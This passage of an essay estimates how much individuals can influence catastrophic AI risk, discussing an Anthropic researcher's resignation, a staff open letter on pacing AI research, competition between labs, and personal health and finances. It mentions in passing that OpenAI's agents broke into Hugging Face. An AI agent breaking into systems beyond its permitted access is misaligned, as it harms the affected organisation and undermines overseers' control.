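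Some effects are easy to trace to Coxon. Evan Hubinger replied to his post, confirming that Anthropic staff believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one (International Business Times Australia, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Journalists and members of Congress then discussed the danger because of what Coxon and his former colleagues had written. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members called for urgent action within three days.

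Coxon's effect on the law is much harder to judge. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his post with uniting three senators from opposite sides behind one piece of legislation, after a decade of hearings had failed to. But better-known insiders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, had already given warnings, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Politicians may have been ready to act, and Coxon may mainly have sped up a response that another resignation would have prompted a few weeks later.

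The response was also uneven. Solender found no sign of urgency among House Republican leaders, and the House had only four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

The New York City Council hearing of 5 October shows why it matters to separate Coxon's influence from other people's. He testified at the request of the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, while members were considering a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also testified. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that, according to Menin, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened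 to subpoena them. Coxon's warning may have made the hearing more prominent, but the council's legal powers seem to have brought in most of the companies, though Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena.

At the hearing, Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the figure was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of these was acceptable. This is a striking statement for a company to make under oath, but nobody has shown that it changed what OpenAI does.

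If Coxon's post had a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing about a law that lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, it saved 82,000 lives in expectation, ten times the average researcher's share in the first example. The one-in-a-thousand chance is a guess. A later resignation would probably achieve less, because the press would find it less surprising.

### A letter from AI company staff

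Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day the letter was released. The next day thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, reported 1,224 signatories and stressed that they were asking for preparation, not for a slowdown now.

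That modest request allowed people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google also signed, although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. The number of signatures therefore shows wide support for having a way to slow automated research, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people want to use it.

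OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements supporting the letter on the first day. The letter also prompted new proposals. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published ideas for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*, after spending most of that week working them out.

Other events merely came at about the same time as the letter. On the day it came out, Sam Altman said on a podcast that the world might have to slow AI development. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) links his remark to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed the week before. OpenAI's summer pause also followed the letter, but the company gave security and dangerous capabilities as its reasons. Amodei's September essay has almost the same title as the letter. He had signed the letter, so it may have influenced his wording, or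 he may already have held the same view.

Dividing the credit equally would give each of the 1,134 first-day signatories about 0.09 per cent of whatever the letter achieved. If the letter lowered the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, each share would be about 7,200 expected lives saved for a few minutes' effort. But removing almost any one name would have changed nothing. The exceptions are probably senior people such as Pachocki, whose names reassured junior staff and attracted reporters, and the organisers, who persuaded the others to sign.

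### Competition and coordination

Under strong competition, one person may have little effect on the transition. If an engineer refuses to work on a dangerous model, her employer hires another engineer. If the company slows down, a rival a few months behind takes the lead. If the United States slows down, China may overtake it. At each step, someone else's work replaces much of what was lost, so an engineer's departure that delays her company by 40 minutes might delay superintelligence by only a few seconds.

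This argument has some force, but the replacement is rarely complete, because rivals often depend on the leader's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They learn from American models, for example by training on their outputs. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. The article concludes that the United States could lose part of its lead without necessarily losing all of it.

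Two AI companies may each be willing to slow down if it is sure the other will, but unwilling to go first. Each sees the other racing and concludes that its rival has no interest in slowing down. Staff at both companies can correct this mistake by saying publicly what they want. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps to create common knowledge that the companies may need a way to coordinate.

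If each company preferred to race even while its rival slowed down, a letter would not be enough, and the companies would need either a law or an agreement with penalties. An agreement among companies could also break antitrust law, so a government may have to take part even if every chief executive is willing to slow down.

Job candidates can influence even the companies they turn down. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic to tell the employers they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. In an account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he claims that other companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in. Amodei also has an interest in believing that his company improves its rivals.

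Coordination increases one person's influence mainly at certain moments, such as when a few more signatures would make a letter newsworthy. People seldom know when such a moment is coming. Someone who acts only when sure of being decisive will almost never act, and if everyone in a movement reasons this way, it will not reach the point where one more person matters.

### Improving one's own chances

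One person usually has a negligible effect on the overall risk from a superintelligence, and she cannot move beyond its reach. She can do much more to make sure she is alive and healthy when it launches, so she should concentrate on that if she cares only about living through the transition.

Suppose quitting would raise a 50-year-old smoker's chance of living another 15 years from 80 to 88 per cent. If superintelligence arrives after 15 years with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, quitting raises her chance of surviving its arrival from 64 to about 70 per cent. That gain of about 6.4 percentage points is 64,000 times the size of a one-in-a-million cut in the probability of catastrophe. Treating high blood pressure or wearing a seat belt would help in the same way, and would also benefit her if superintelligence never arrived.

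Her finances need to suit more than one future. If she stops saving because she expects either extinction or abundance by 2030, she could be poor at seventy if neither comes. A pension invested in many companies would help her in that case, and also if AI took over her job, as long as governments kept enforcing property rights. A store of food and medicine could help her survive a cyberattack or a limited pandemic, but not a catastrophe that kills everyone.
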